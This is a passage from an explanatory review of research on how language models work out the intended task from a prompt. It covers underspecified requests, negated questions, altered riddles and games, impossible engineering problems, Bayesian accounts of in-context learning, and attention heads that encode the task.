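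When the prompt instead dictated the procedure, the code was almost always suitable, but only 2.4% of the older models' suitable responses and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption that the procedure needs. A user could get correct code for the stated method without learning that its predictions would be wrong if past decisions had unrecorded reasons.

Users may not catch these errors. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favor.

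Asking the model afterwards helps somewhat. Zhang and Coston asked the older models to state, as a percentage, how confident they were that their choice of training records avoided distortion from services. The models could answer "N/A" if their code made no attempt to avoid it. They answered "N/A" for 306 of 410 responses with unsuitable code and 104 of 830 with suitable code. But in 331 of 1,260 cases, a model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage and then gave a level of confidence when asked to choose from verbal categories. The follow-up question also mentioned the distortion, so only a user who already suspected it would know to ask.

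### Recognizing the kind of problem

Choosing between $E[Y \mid X]$ and $E[Y(0) \mid X]$ is one step in turning a practical goal into a statistical problem. *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do two earlier steps, recognizing what type of analysis a situation calls for and finding the relevant variables. Its benchmark, StatFormBench, has 1,013 problems from five statistics textbooks and a library of data-science cases, sorted into 20 broad and 85 narrow categories.

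Without solved examples, the best of 14 models chose the right narrow category 72.0% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing among the 85 categories. The best score for overlap with the correct set of variables was 63.2, and no model was consistently best at both parts.

More elaborate prompting gave small or inconsistent gains on StatFormBench, but a few sentences of context made a large difference in Zhang and Coston's experiment. This may be because those sentences gave the model facts about the user's purpose, which general advice on how to approach a problem can't provide.

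Recognizing the category would not have been enough for the hotline either. Both targets require predicting the same yes/no outcome, possibly with the same statistical method, and may differ only in which records the program learns from. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) found a similar gap in questions about cause and effect. The model it tested named the right broad research strategy in 81.0% of cases but got all the details right, including the quantity to estimate, in only 37.9%.

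A model can return a wrong estimate even when the request states which quantity to estimate. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) gave models research questions that were already specified and checked the estimates from their code. Of 426 programs that ran without an error, 9.4% produced an estimate more than 50% away from the reference value, and another 6.1% produced no estimate that the scorer could extract. The fact that code runs is therefore weak evidence that it computed the intended quantity.

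### Other requirements that users leave out

A prompt that does not say which quantity to predict is an extreme case of a common problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that a model could behave in several valid but inconsistent ways. The researchers collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

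In 41.1% of cases, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, accuracy was 22.6% lower when the prompt left a requirement out. The models guessed 70.7% of format requirements but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning travelers about the weather. Correcting for past decisions resembles a conditional requirement, because it matters only when those decisions affected the outcomes and the user wants to know what would happen without them.

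Accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as prompts listed more of them, so listing every requirement is not a complete solution. Zhang and Coston's full guidance avoided this problem, probably because it added only a few closely related instructions.

Relying on a model to guess is also risky when the model changes. Yang and colleagues found that large drops in accuracy after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. With Zhang and Coston's unguided employment prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred the intended target in 29 of 30 responses, but the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in only 3.

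## When a familiar task replaces the one that was asked for

A model sometimes does a more familiar task than the one it was given, even when the instruction is clear, so adding detail to the prompt does not always help. For example, a model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may answer "Madrid".

This differs from Webson and Pavlick's misleading instructions, where a model lost points for doing what it was told. In the question about Spain, the stated task is also the intended one, so any city other than Madrid would earn full marks, while "Madrid" answers a different question.

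### Negated questions and forbidden words

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing tests of factual knowledge, reasoning and image understanding. They asked each model the original and the negated question separately, and looked only at cases where the model had answered the original correctly. The table shows results for four of the eight models, in percent:

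| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 39.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 44.8 | 37.4 |

When models changed their answer, between 87% and 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city. So when models failed, they usually gave a sensible answer to the original question.

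Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues looked for the reason inside the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, where one component helps retrieve the original answer by giving weight to words such as "Spain". Negation reduced that weight from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. In the second case, the "not" still had an effect inside the model, but it was too weak to change the answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly found that models respond internally to negation even though they are much less accurate on negated prompts.

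Yoon and colleagues got much better results by training the same Gemma model to move further from its original answer when it had been more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from the test used for training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five tests. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

Banning a word is another kind of negation. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. Let $P_0$ be the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it. Rana fitted this curve to 40,000 answers:

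$$\Pr(\text{forbidden word}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}.$$

The curve gives 5% for a word the model would never have used anyway, 17% for a word with a $P_0$ of one half, and 45% for a word it would certainly have used. Individual prompts varied widely around these averages.

Some of the prompts, though, also required an answer of exactly one English word, and no single word except "Paris" correctly names the capital of France. On those prompts, the model could obey the ban only by giving a wrong or evasive answer. The curve therefore probably overstates how often the model would break a ban that left it a good alternative.

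The wording of a prohibition can also affect how models comply with it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) found that patterns of compliance differed between direct negations, more complex negations, and instructions to avoid or exclude something, even though the target and the scoring stayed the same.

Negated sentences are also hard to score. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open models endorsed an action in 29% of cases when the prompt used "should" and in 80% when it used "should NOT". The 80% figure counts disagreement with the "should NOT" sentence as approval of the action. If some of those replies were a bare "no", they could have meant "No, they shouldn't", in which case the true rate of approval would be lower.

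### Instructions that run against training habits

Companies train models on example answers that are correct, tidy and well formatted. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, asked what happens when a user wants the opposite. Their test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, of eight kinds. The table gives scores on the English half, in percent, for three of the 22 models:

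| Kind of instruction | What the model should do | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | point out that no option is right | 57 | 30 | 18 |
| Intentional textual flaws | make a set number of typing errors | 88 | 84 | 38 |
| Code without comments | write bare code | 83 | 80 | 72 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | give ten tips without lists or paragraphs | 68 | 47 | 30 |
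| Deliberately incorrect answers | get a set number of easy questions wrong | 79 | 90 | 0 |
| Instructional induction | answer a simple question that resembles a standard problem | 71 | 62 | 39 |
| Mid-turn modification | follow only the last of several changed requests | 85 | 61 | 50 |
| Counterfactual answering | answer from a text that contains a false statement | 82 | 85 | 62 |
| All questions | | 76 | 67 | 34 |

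A language model scored the answers against criteria written for each question. The researchers chose the best judge model for each kind of instruction and improved its prompt, which raised its accuracy from 88% to 98% on answers that experts had checked.

In some failures, the model clearly does a familiar task instead of the stated one. Doubao-1.6, told to answer only one of five easy questions correctly, answered all five correctly, as it would in an ordinary quiz. Another prompt gave a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms, added the data of a typical physics problem, and then asked for the car's weight. Claude 4 Opus calculated a weight of about 91 kilograms.

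In other failures, the model attempts the right task but makes a mistake. For example, Claude 4 Opus misspelled four words in a sentence that should have had three errors. The questions with no right option are a separate case because they contain no unusual instruction. In one, Claude 4 Opus correctly worked out that a cup weighs 75 grams, saw that this was not an option, and chose 45 grams because it thought it had to choose. The total score counts all these failures, so it doesn't measure how often models do the wrong task.

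The study reports that models do better when they reason before answering. The largest Qwen3 model scored 54.2% on the English half in its reasoning version and 40.3% in its ordinary version. But on questions with no right option, the reasoning version scored 5.9% and the ordinary one 34.8%. A smaller Qwen3 pair showed the same reversal, and both pairs showed it in Chinese too. Reasoning may make a model better at following explicit odd instructions, but also more likely to keep looking for an answer among the options when none is right.

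When the researchers took the best of 32 answers to each question, four of five models scored close to 90% or higher. This suggests that the models can follow these instructions, although an ordinary user gets only one answer and has no judge to pick the best.

Later scores show slow and uneven progress. Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 78.9% for GPT-5, 75.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 79.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3% for GPT-5.2, which is lower than GPT-5's score in the earlier card. These comparisons are rough, since GPT-5 averaged only 74.9% over the two languages in the original study, compared with 78.9% in the Seed1.8 card. Neither card covers the newest models.

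### Well-known puzzles with a changed detail

A famous puzzle can lead a model to the wrong task even when the instructions are ordinary. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday.

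Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, ten times each. They also tested 100 people, who each saw three original riddles and three altered ones. Any logically valid solution counted as correct. These are some of the results, in percent:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
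| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

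The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials in which a person already knew the riddle, while the models had memorized many of them. The people had no remembered answer to repeat, so their success on the altered riddles does not show that they would resist one. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and the results may differ with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop shows that a model can have memorized the riddles well and still account for the change.

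An earlier test found the same pattern in models released between October 2024 and May 2025. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often repeating the memorized solution to the original. The best of five small open models solved fewer than half of the puzzles.

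### A familiar game with its rules swapped

In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. In the iterated version they play repeatedly, and a well-known strategy called tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the other prisoner's last move.

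Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, swapped the words "cooperate" and "defect" in these rules, so each prisoner served one year if both "defected". The study used three wordings. The first named the game. The second left out the name but kept the prisoners and the two words. The third described a competition in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars.

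Ong recorded the first move of GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, both from 2024, in 20 runs per condition. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model chose the move that is better for both players if both choose it. That move is "cooperate" under the usual rules and "defect" under the swapped ones.

| Wording | Model | Usual rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | both, with or without reasoning | 100 | 0 |
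| Game not named | GPT-4o, with reasoning | 100 | 35 |
| | GPT-4o, without reasoning | 100 | 70 |
| | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 90 | 15 |
| | Mistral-Nemo, without reasoning | 100 | 0 |
| Neutral | GPT-4o, with reasoning | 95 | 100 |
| | GPT-4o, without reasoning | 75 | 70 |
| | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 89 | 75 |
| | Mistral-Nemo, without reasoning | 100 | 90 |

When the prompt named the game, the models always chose "cooperate", regardless of the rules. This alone doesn't prove that they ignored the rules. Under the swapped rules, "cooperate" gives a prisoner a shorter sentence whatever the other prisoner does, so a purely selfish player would choose it too.

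The models' explanations make that reading unlikely. When given the swapped rules, both models cited tit-for-tat and its cooperative first move. GPT-4o recognized the game even when the prompt did not name it, and restated part of the usual rules instead of the swapped ones. Under neutral wording, the same models mostly chose the move that was better for both players. But Ong's neutral version also replaced prison with money, so the loaded words may not explain the whole difference.

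Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen such presumptions. GPT-4o adapted to the swapped rules in 7 of 20 runs with reasoning, compared with 14 of 20 without it. But the samples are small, and under neutral wording GPT-4o adapted more often with reasoning.

### Engineering problems that have no solution

A request to solve a problem normally implies that it has a solution. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem is sound and the other is physically impossible because a single figure or assumption is different. In one pair, the loads on a beam must lift its left end by 3.49 millimetres, but in the flawed version a gauge shows this end 2.84 millimetres lower.

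The ordinary prompt did not mention flaws, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted "cannot solve" or a missing answer as a rejection. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Skill at mechanics does not fully explain the difference. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed problems, many more than Opus 4.8, even though it solved fewer of 25 other sound problems (16, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8).

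Yang and Wang then varied the instruction and the answer format, which gives four kinds of prompt:

| | "Solved" or "cannot solve" | "Solved" or "flawed", with the type of defect and a reason |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to check | ordinary prompt | changed format only |
| Instruction to check for flaws | warning only | warning and changed format |

Yang and Wang tested the four combinations of the warning and the changed format at different times and partly on different problems. A complete factorial experiment would test all four at the same time on the same problems, to measure the effect of each change separately and together. On nine pairs, five Anthropic models rejected the flawed problem in 43 of 45 cases with the warning alone and in 43 of 45 with the changed format alone. Because Yang and Wang ran these tests at different times, the equal results do not prove that the two changes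 are equally effective.

The effect of the format alone is better established, since Yang and Wang ran that prompt and the ordinary one over the same period. Each cell gives the number of problems with the ordinary format, then with the changed one:

| Model | Pairs | Flawed problems rejected | Sound problems solved | Sound problems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
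| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 |

The changed format caused few false alarms, but three of the models solved fewer sound problems with it, mostly for reasons other than false alarms. Sonnet 5.5, for example, solved four fewer sound problems without rejecting any. It gained so little from the new format that the number of pairs it got entirely right fell from 26 to 25. The gain for Opus 5 is uncertain, because its results with the ordinary format had varied across three earlier runs, in which it rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems.

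The ordinary format already let the models reject a problem, so they did not simply lack a way to object. But "Cannot solve" can also mean that a problem is too hard. The open model gpt-oss-120b used it that way, rejecting 10 flawed problems and 14 sound ones because they were hard to calculate by hand. A field for the type of defect instead implies that some problems have defects and that finding them is part of the task. The answer format therefore helps indicate what the task is, even when the instruction stays the same.

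### When the usual task is a sensible guess

Doing the usual task can be reasonable if the odd wording is probably a slip. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is one letter away from "What is now the capital of Spain?", which people are more likely to ask. Most people who type something close to a famous riddle probably mean the original. People make such guesses too, like the students who decided that a question about grammar was really about truth.

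The engineering study contains the best evidence for this view. Between them, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies and solved a corrected problem in 11. In eight of those 11, they ignored the impossible gauge reading, as an engineer might if a gauge were faulty. Their error was to report the original problem as "solved". In five replies the correction appeared only in the prose, so a program that reads the structured answer would miss it.

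Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence of the models in their riddle experiment. If nearly all riddle-like questions in the training data had tricks, looking for a trick would be statistically rational. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the content calls for one. This doesn't fully answer the defence, because a reader could check the content and still suspect a mistake in the question. The prompt also required one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to mention that suspicion. But the altered riddles make sense as written, and a model that answers the original riddle without saying so gives the user no chance to correct the guess.

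A slip is a much less plausible explanation when the prompt spells out the unusual request, for example by asking for exactly one right answer out of five, forbidding a particular word by name, or rewriting all four outcomes of a game. The link between confidence and repetition in negated questions also suggests habit more than a charitable reading of the prompt, since knowing the capital of Spain very well is no reason to think that the user mistyped. This link is not conclusive evidence, because a negated question about a very familiar fact may also look more like a slip.

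Telling the model that the oddity may be real can help separate the two explanations. If the model was only guessing that the user had made a mistake, this should change its behaviour. The changed format in the engineering study did roughly this, and Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 flawed problems instead of 9. But in most of its failures in the first round of tests with the ordinary prompt, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw. The new format may therefore have made it look for flaws it would otherwise have missed, as well as report those it had noticed.

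## How a model infers the task from its prompt

A model that gives the old solution to an altered riddle does a task that the prompt resembles and that training made familiar. Resemblance and familiarity both have a place in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{task}) \times P(\text{task}).$$

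The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a text about this task would contain this wording. The last term is the prior, the probability of the task before the model reads the prompt. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results for all candidate tasks to add up to one.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two possible tasks, natural language inference (NLI) with a prior probability of 0.8 and judging sentiment with a prior probability of 0.2. The prior odds are then 4 to 1 in favor of NLI. The prompt's wording changes these odds only if it is more likely under one task than under the other.

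| Wording in the prompt | Odds, NLI to sentiment | Probability of NLI |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence, equally likely under both | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Three times likelier under sentiment | 4 to 3 | 0.57 |
| Ten times likelier under sentiment | 4 to 10 | 0.29 |

In the second row, the products are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for NLI and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for sentiment. They sum to 1.4, so the probability of NLI is 0.8 / 1.4 ≈ 0.57. A model that always does the more probable task would keep doing NLI until the wording was more than four times as likely under sentiment as under NLI. A misleading instruction could therefore have no visible effect, and a slightly stronger one could change every answer.

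Solved examples in the prompt are further evidence of the task. If each one is five times as likely when the task is NLI, two of them multiply the odds of NLI by 25. Even with the most misleading wording in the table, this raises the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. The calculation assumes that the examples are independent given the task. The result is consistent with Webson and Pavlick's experiment, in which a few examples made up for an irrelevant instruction.

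A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model predicting the next word of a biography benefits from working out that the text is a biography. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls such a hidden property of a document a latent concept. The paper proposes that when the same model later reads a prompt with several solved examples, it infers the concept that the examples share. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits Xie and colleagues as the first to interpret learning from a prompt in this way.

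The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* explains the mathematical setting, in which each training document begins with a concept drawn from a prior. The concept sets the probabilities of a simple random process that produces the document's words. If the probability of the right concept approaches one as the prompt gains examples, the model has in effect selected a task.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a small artificial dataset. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, learned from examples in the prompt, and so did LSTMs, an older kind. Larger models did this better even when they were no better at predicting the training text. The order of the examples mattered, and some prompts worked better with no examples. Real models behave in all these ways too, but real training text does not come with a known list of concepts, so the match is only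 suggestive.

Later theorists relaxed some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes one result that limits the error to $\log(N)/\tau$ for data from a certain mixture of $N$ sources, where $\tau$ is the length of the context. Going from 16 possible sources to 256 doubles this limit, and doubling the length of the context halves it. A large number of candidate tasks is therefore not a serious obstacle if the prompt is long and informative.

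Xie and colleagues' theory is about solved examples, so applying it to written instructions means extending it. The Stanford AI Lab begins to do this in a blog post, suggesting that every part of a prompt, including its format, can carry information about the task. That would explain why a quoted sentence followed by a question mark helped some models do NLI even when the surrounding words were about zoning.

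Bayes' rule is only a model of behaviour here. The numbers in the table are invented, and a language model could behave as if it weighed tasks this way without computing any such probabilities. The rule can also explain opposite results. If T0++ does NLI when asked about grammar, we can say that its prior for NLI was high, and if it stops, we can say that the wording was strong evidence. Testing the rule therefore requires using it to predict results before anyone sees them.

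### Recognizing a known task and learning a new one

If a model can only choose among the tasks it was trained on, a new task has a prior probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways examples can help. *Task recognition* means identifying a familiar task from the examples and then using what the model learned about it in training. *Task learning* means picking up a new relation between inputs and labels from the examples. If a prompt contains film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" at random, a model can't learn from the labels which reviews are favorable, but it can still recognize that the task is to classify sentiment. If the labels are instead "@" and "#", used consistently, the model has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which kind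 of review.

Pan and colleagues tested the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families on a range of classification datasets. Recognition alone gave substantial scores, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it improved steadily with more examples. A small model that ignores unusual labels may therefore have recognized the ordinary task correctly but be unable to learn the altered one.

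The two abilities may also compete with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both through a model's original training and found that the stronger the competition, the worse the model was at learning from prompts. They also combined two small models adaptively, and the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

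Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested the prediction about new tasks directly. They ran three sizes of LLaMA-2 on customer reviews, film reviews and news reports. In one condition, they replaced the answers in the examples with other strings, creating a task that was almost certainly not in the training data. A model that could only select known tasks should have scored about as well as random guessing.

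With few examples, the 70-billion-parameter model scored near chance. With more, its score rose above 80%, and on two of the three datasets it matched the score with ordinary labels. Even the 7-billion-parameter model scored well above chance with 32 examples. So the simplest version of the theory, in which a prompt only picks an item from a fixed list, is wrong.

In the other condition, Li and colleagues kept the answers unchanged and altered the text to be classified, including words such as "Review". The 70-billion-parameter model scored at or below chance, however many examples it was given. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples scored about 50%, compared with 41% for random guessing, so the examples contained some usable information.

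Li and colleagues conclude that models combine tasks they already know. A model might first judge a review's sentiment as usual and then translate "positive" into the new label. It can't do the first step if the review is unreadable. When they tested the translation step alone, the model averaged about 93% on the two sentiment labels and 94% on the news topics. It averaged only 60% on the labels of another dataset, DBpedia, where a linear method scored almost 100%.

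The contrast between the two conditions is less decisive than it looks, because a model has more to learn when the reviews are altered than when the answers are. It has to relearn a vocabulary rather than learn a code for a few labels. The classifier beat guessing by only nine points, which suggests that relearning the vocabulary is hard for any learner without prior knowledge. Still, the idea of combined tasks repairs the Bayesian account, since a new task need not have a prior of zero if it consists of familiar parts.

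### A solved example that outweighs the instruction

The written definition and solved examples in a prompt are usually for the same task. In *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that combined two tasks. Each prompt began with the definition of one task and a solved example of it. The prompt then gave the definition of a second task and an input to answer, but no solved example of that task. The researchers combined ten example tasks with five target tasks and chose examples that were similar in meaning to the input.

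One target task was to label a sentence from financial news as negative, positive or neutral. The accuracies, in percent, depended heavily on the example that came first:

| Task of the solved example | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 34.1 | 65.4 | 57.5 |
| Parts of speech | 1.4 | 2.2 | 50.3 |
| Names in a sentence | 0.4 | 13.2 | 64.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 65.0 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
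| Topics of news reports | 62.1 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
| NLI | 62.7 | 79.0 | 72.2 |

In the part-of-speech prompts, the example was a sentence such as "Net profit 6.08 vs 3.98" with a grammatical code for each word. The prompt then defined the sentiment task and named its three labels. Chatterjee and colleagues print one reply in which the 13-billion-parameter model answered with the grammatical codes "NNP CD NNP CD". The model did the example's task, even though the definition of the sentiment task was closer to the question.

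Poor judgement of sentiment can't explain a score of 1.4%, because random guessing among three labels would get about 33%. However, some failures were not simply answers to the wrong task. After an example about names, the same model answered one question with "NNNNNN", which is not a valid answer to either task. The correct label was "neutral", and Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the model mixed the two tasks by repeating the label's first letter once per word. They don't report how many errors of each kind the model made, so the share of wrong-task answers is unknown.

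One example of the right task restored most of the larger LLaMA-2 model's accuracy. Adding a solved financial sentence after the part-of-speech example raised its score from 2.2% to 65.1%. It scored 86.0% with the financial example alone, so the part-of-speech example still lowered its score by about 21 points. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% with or without the part-of-speech example, no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 was much less affected by the conflict in the first place. All three models are several generations old.

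Examples from other tasks still helped on average. They raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over the five targets by 107%, from 18.4% to about 38%. Much of this gain probably came from answering in the right form. Without an example, the model got 4.2% on medical questions with four options, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it can't have been choosing an option most of the time. With a part-of-speech example, which contains no medical content and no options, it got 26.2%. The model seems to have learned little from the example except to answer with a label.

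A single word can also affect which task a model is likely to infer. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added the phrase "without generating unrelated text" to the instruction "Answer the following question". In other versions, they replaced "text" with nouns typical of particular tasks in FLAN, the collection of instruction templates on which the tested models had been trained. None of these versions changes what the user wants.

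The largest model, FLAN-UL2, scored 53.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, without any added phrase. With the task-typical nouns, it averaged 33.3%. "Answers" lowered its score by about one point, and "questions" lowered it by 35. The smallest of the three models was less affected, losing only 1.3 points on average.

This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the likelihood depends on how often a wording accompanies a task in training, not on what the wording means. However, Suzuki and colleagues did not identify what the models did instead, and because they scored answers by exact match, some of the lost points may come from correct answers in an unexpected form.

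### Parts of the model that name the task

A model's answers show which task it chose but not how it chose, so researchers have to examine the calculations inside the model. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tried this with prompts such as "Word: Germany Label: Berlin Word: Japan Label:". It tested whether the label "Berlin" activates the word "capital" inside the model, although "capital" is not in the prompt. Models recognized the task in some datasets but not in others. With film reviews, for example, the word "sentiment" did not stand out clearly.

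Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, ran a much larger search of attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words and add it to the model's running calculation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used for most of their main results, has 1,024 of them. The study covers 13 models from three families and 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving the opposite of a word or translating a word into French.

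A head's output is a list of numbers, not a word. But a language model already has a final step that turns such a list into scores for every word in its vocabulary. Yang and colleagues applied this step early, to the output of one head at a time, and looked at the ten words with the highest scores. These are some of the results:

| Prompt | Head | Highest-scoring words include |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
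| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |
| The antonym of push is | layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |

The second row is the strongest evidence because its prompt contains only names of places, whereas in the first prompt the head could be repeating the word "city". The head's output describes the task rather than giving the answer, "Tokyo". Other heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, produce the answer.

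To count heads that name the task, Yang and colleagues listed descriptive words for each task, such as forms of "city" and "capital" for capitals. They counted a head if its top ten words included at least one from the list for at least 10% of the prompts in a given style. They counted separately for prompts with instructions and prompts with examples, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for both styles.

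An overlap doesn't prove that the heads affect the answer, so Yang and colleagues also copied their outputs between prompts. For the capitals task, the procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts that ask for a capital, and record what the task-naming heads produce.
2. Average these outputs over the prompts, so that they carry the general task and not one particular city.
3. Run the model on the bare prompt "Japan:", which does not indicate a task.
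4. During this run, replace the heads' own outputs with the average, multiplied by a chosen factor, and see whether the model now answers "Tokyo".

Copying raised accuracy about as much whether the recordings came from instructions or from examples. Recordings from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. Depending on the task, the copied outputs recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance. These heads therefore carry most of the task information the model needs for some tasks but only a small part of it for others, where something else must carry the rest.

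Signal strength also helps explain failures. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more task-naming heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that led to errors. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose together with the number of activated heads or the strength of their output as the prompt gained examples. Copying the heads' amplified outputs from successful prompts into failed ones corrected some answers. It also made more of the retrieval heads produce the right answer, which suggests that the task-naming heads guide the retrieval heads.

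Yang and colleagues link the effect of extra examples to a Bayesian theory in which each example shifts a model's belief a little further. A signal that grows as examples are added fits that theory, but its strength is not a probability and can't be read as a value for the prior, such as 0.8.

The same heads affected longer outputs. When the researchers moderately amplified the heads for "Python", the model switched from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. In one example, the Python code appears inside JavaScript comments, as if both tasks were still active. With more amplification, the model wrote "Python" over and over. On questions that combine two tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located, activating the heads for both tasks recovered 12% to 50% of performance.

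Models without instruction tuning also have task-naming heads. For most tasks they have fewer than instruction-tuned models do, but the heads are largely the same and have similar effects. This agrees with Hewitt and colleagues' evidence that a model already connects instructions with suitable responses before instruction tuning.

### An ambiguous example and a competing task

One of the 17 tasks is to name the company that makes a product. Yang and colleagues noticed a strange error with the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The model answered "America", but the intended answer was Dodge, the maker of the Bluesmobile, which is the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*.

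The first pair, Siri and Apple, indicates the intended task of naming a product's maker. The second pair is ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from, so the pair also fits the task of naming a product's country. The model applied this second task to the Bluesmobile and gave a sensible answer to it, "America".

To check this explanation, Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing the ambiguous North Korean pair with prompts containing a clear pair such as "Gmail: Google". The number of pairs and the products in question were the same, so the model's knowledge of the products could not explain a difference. With the ambiguous pair, fewer heads signalled the intended task, their signals were weaker, and the heads for the unintended country task were more active.

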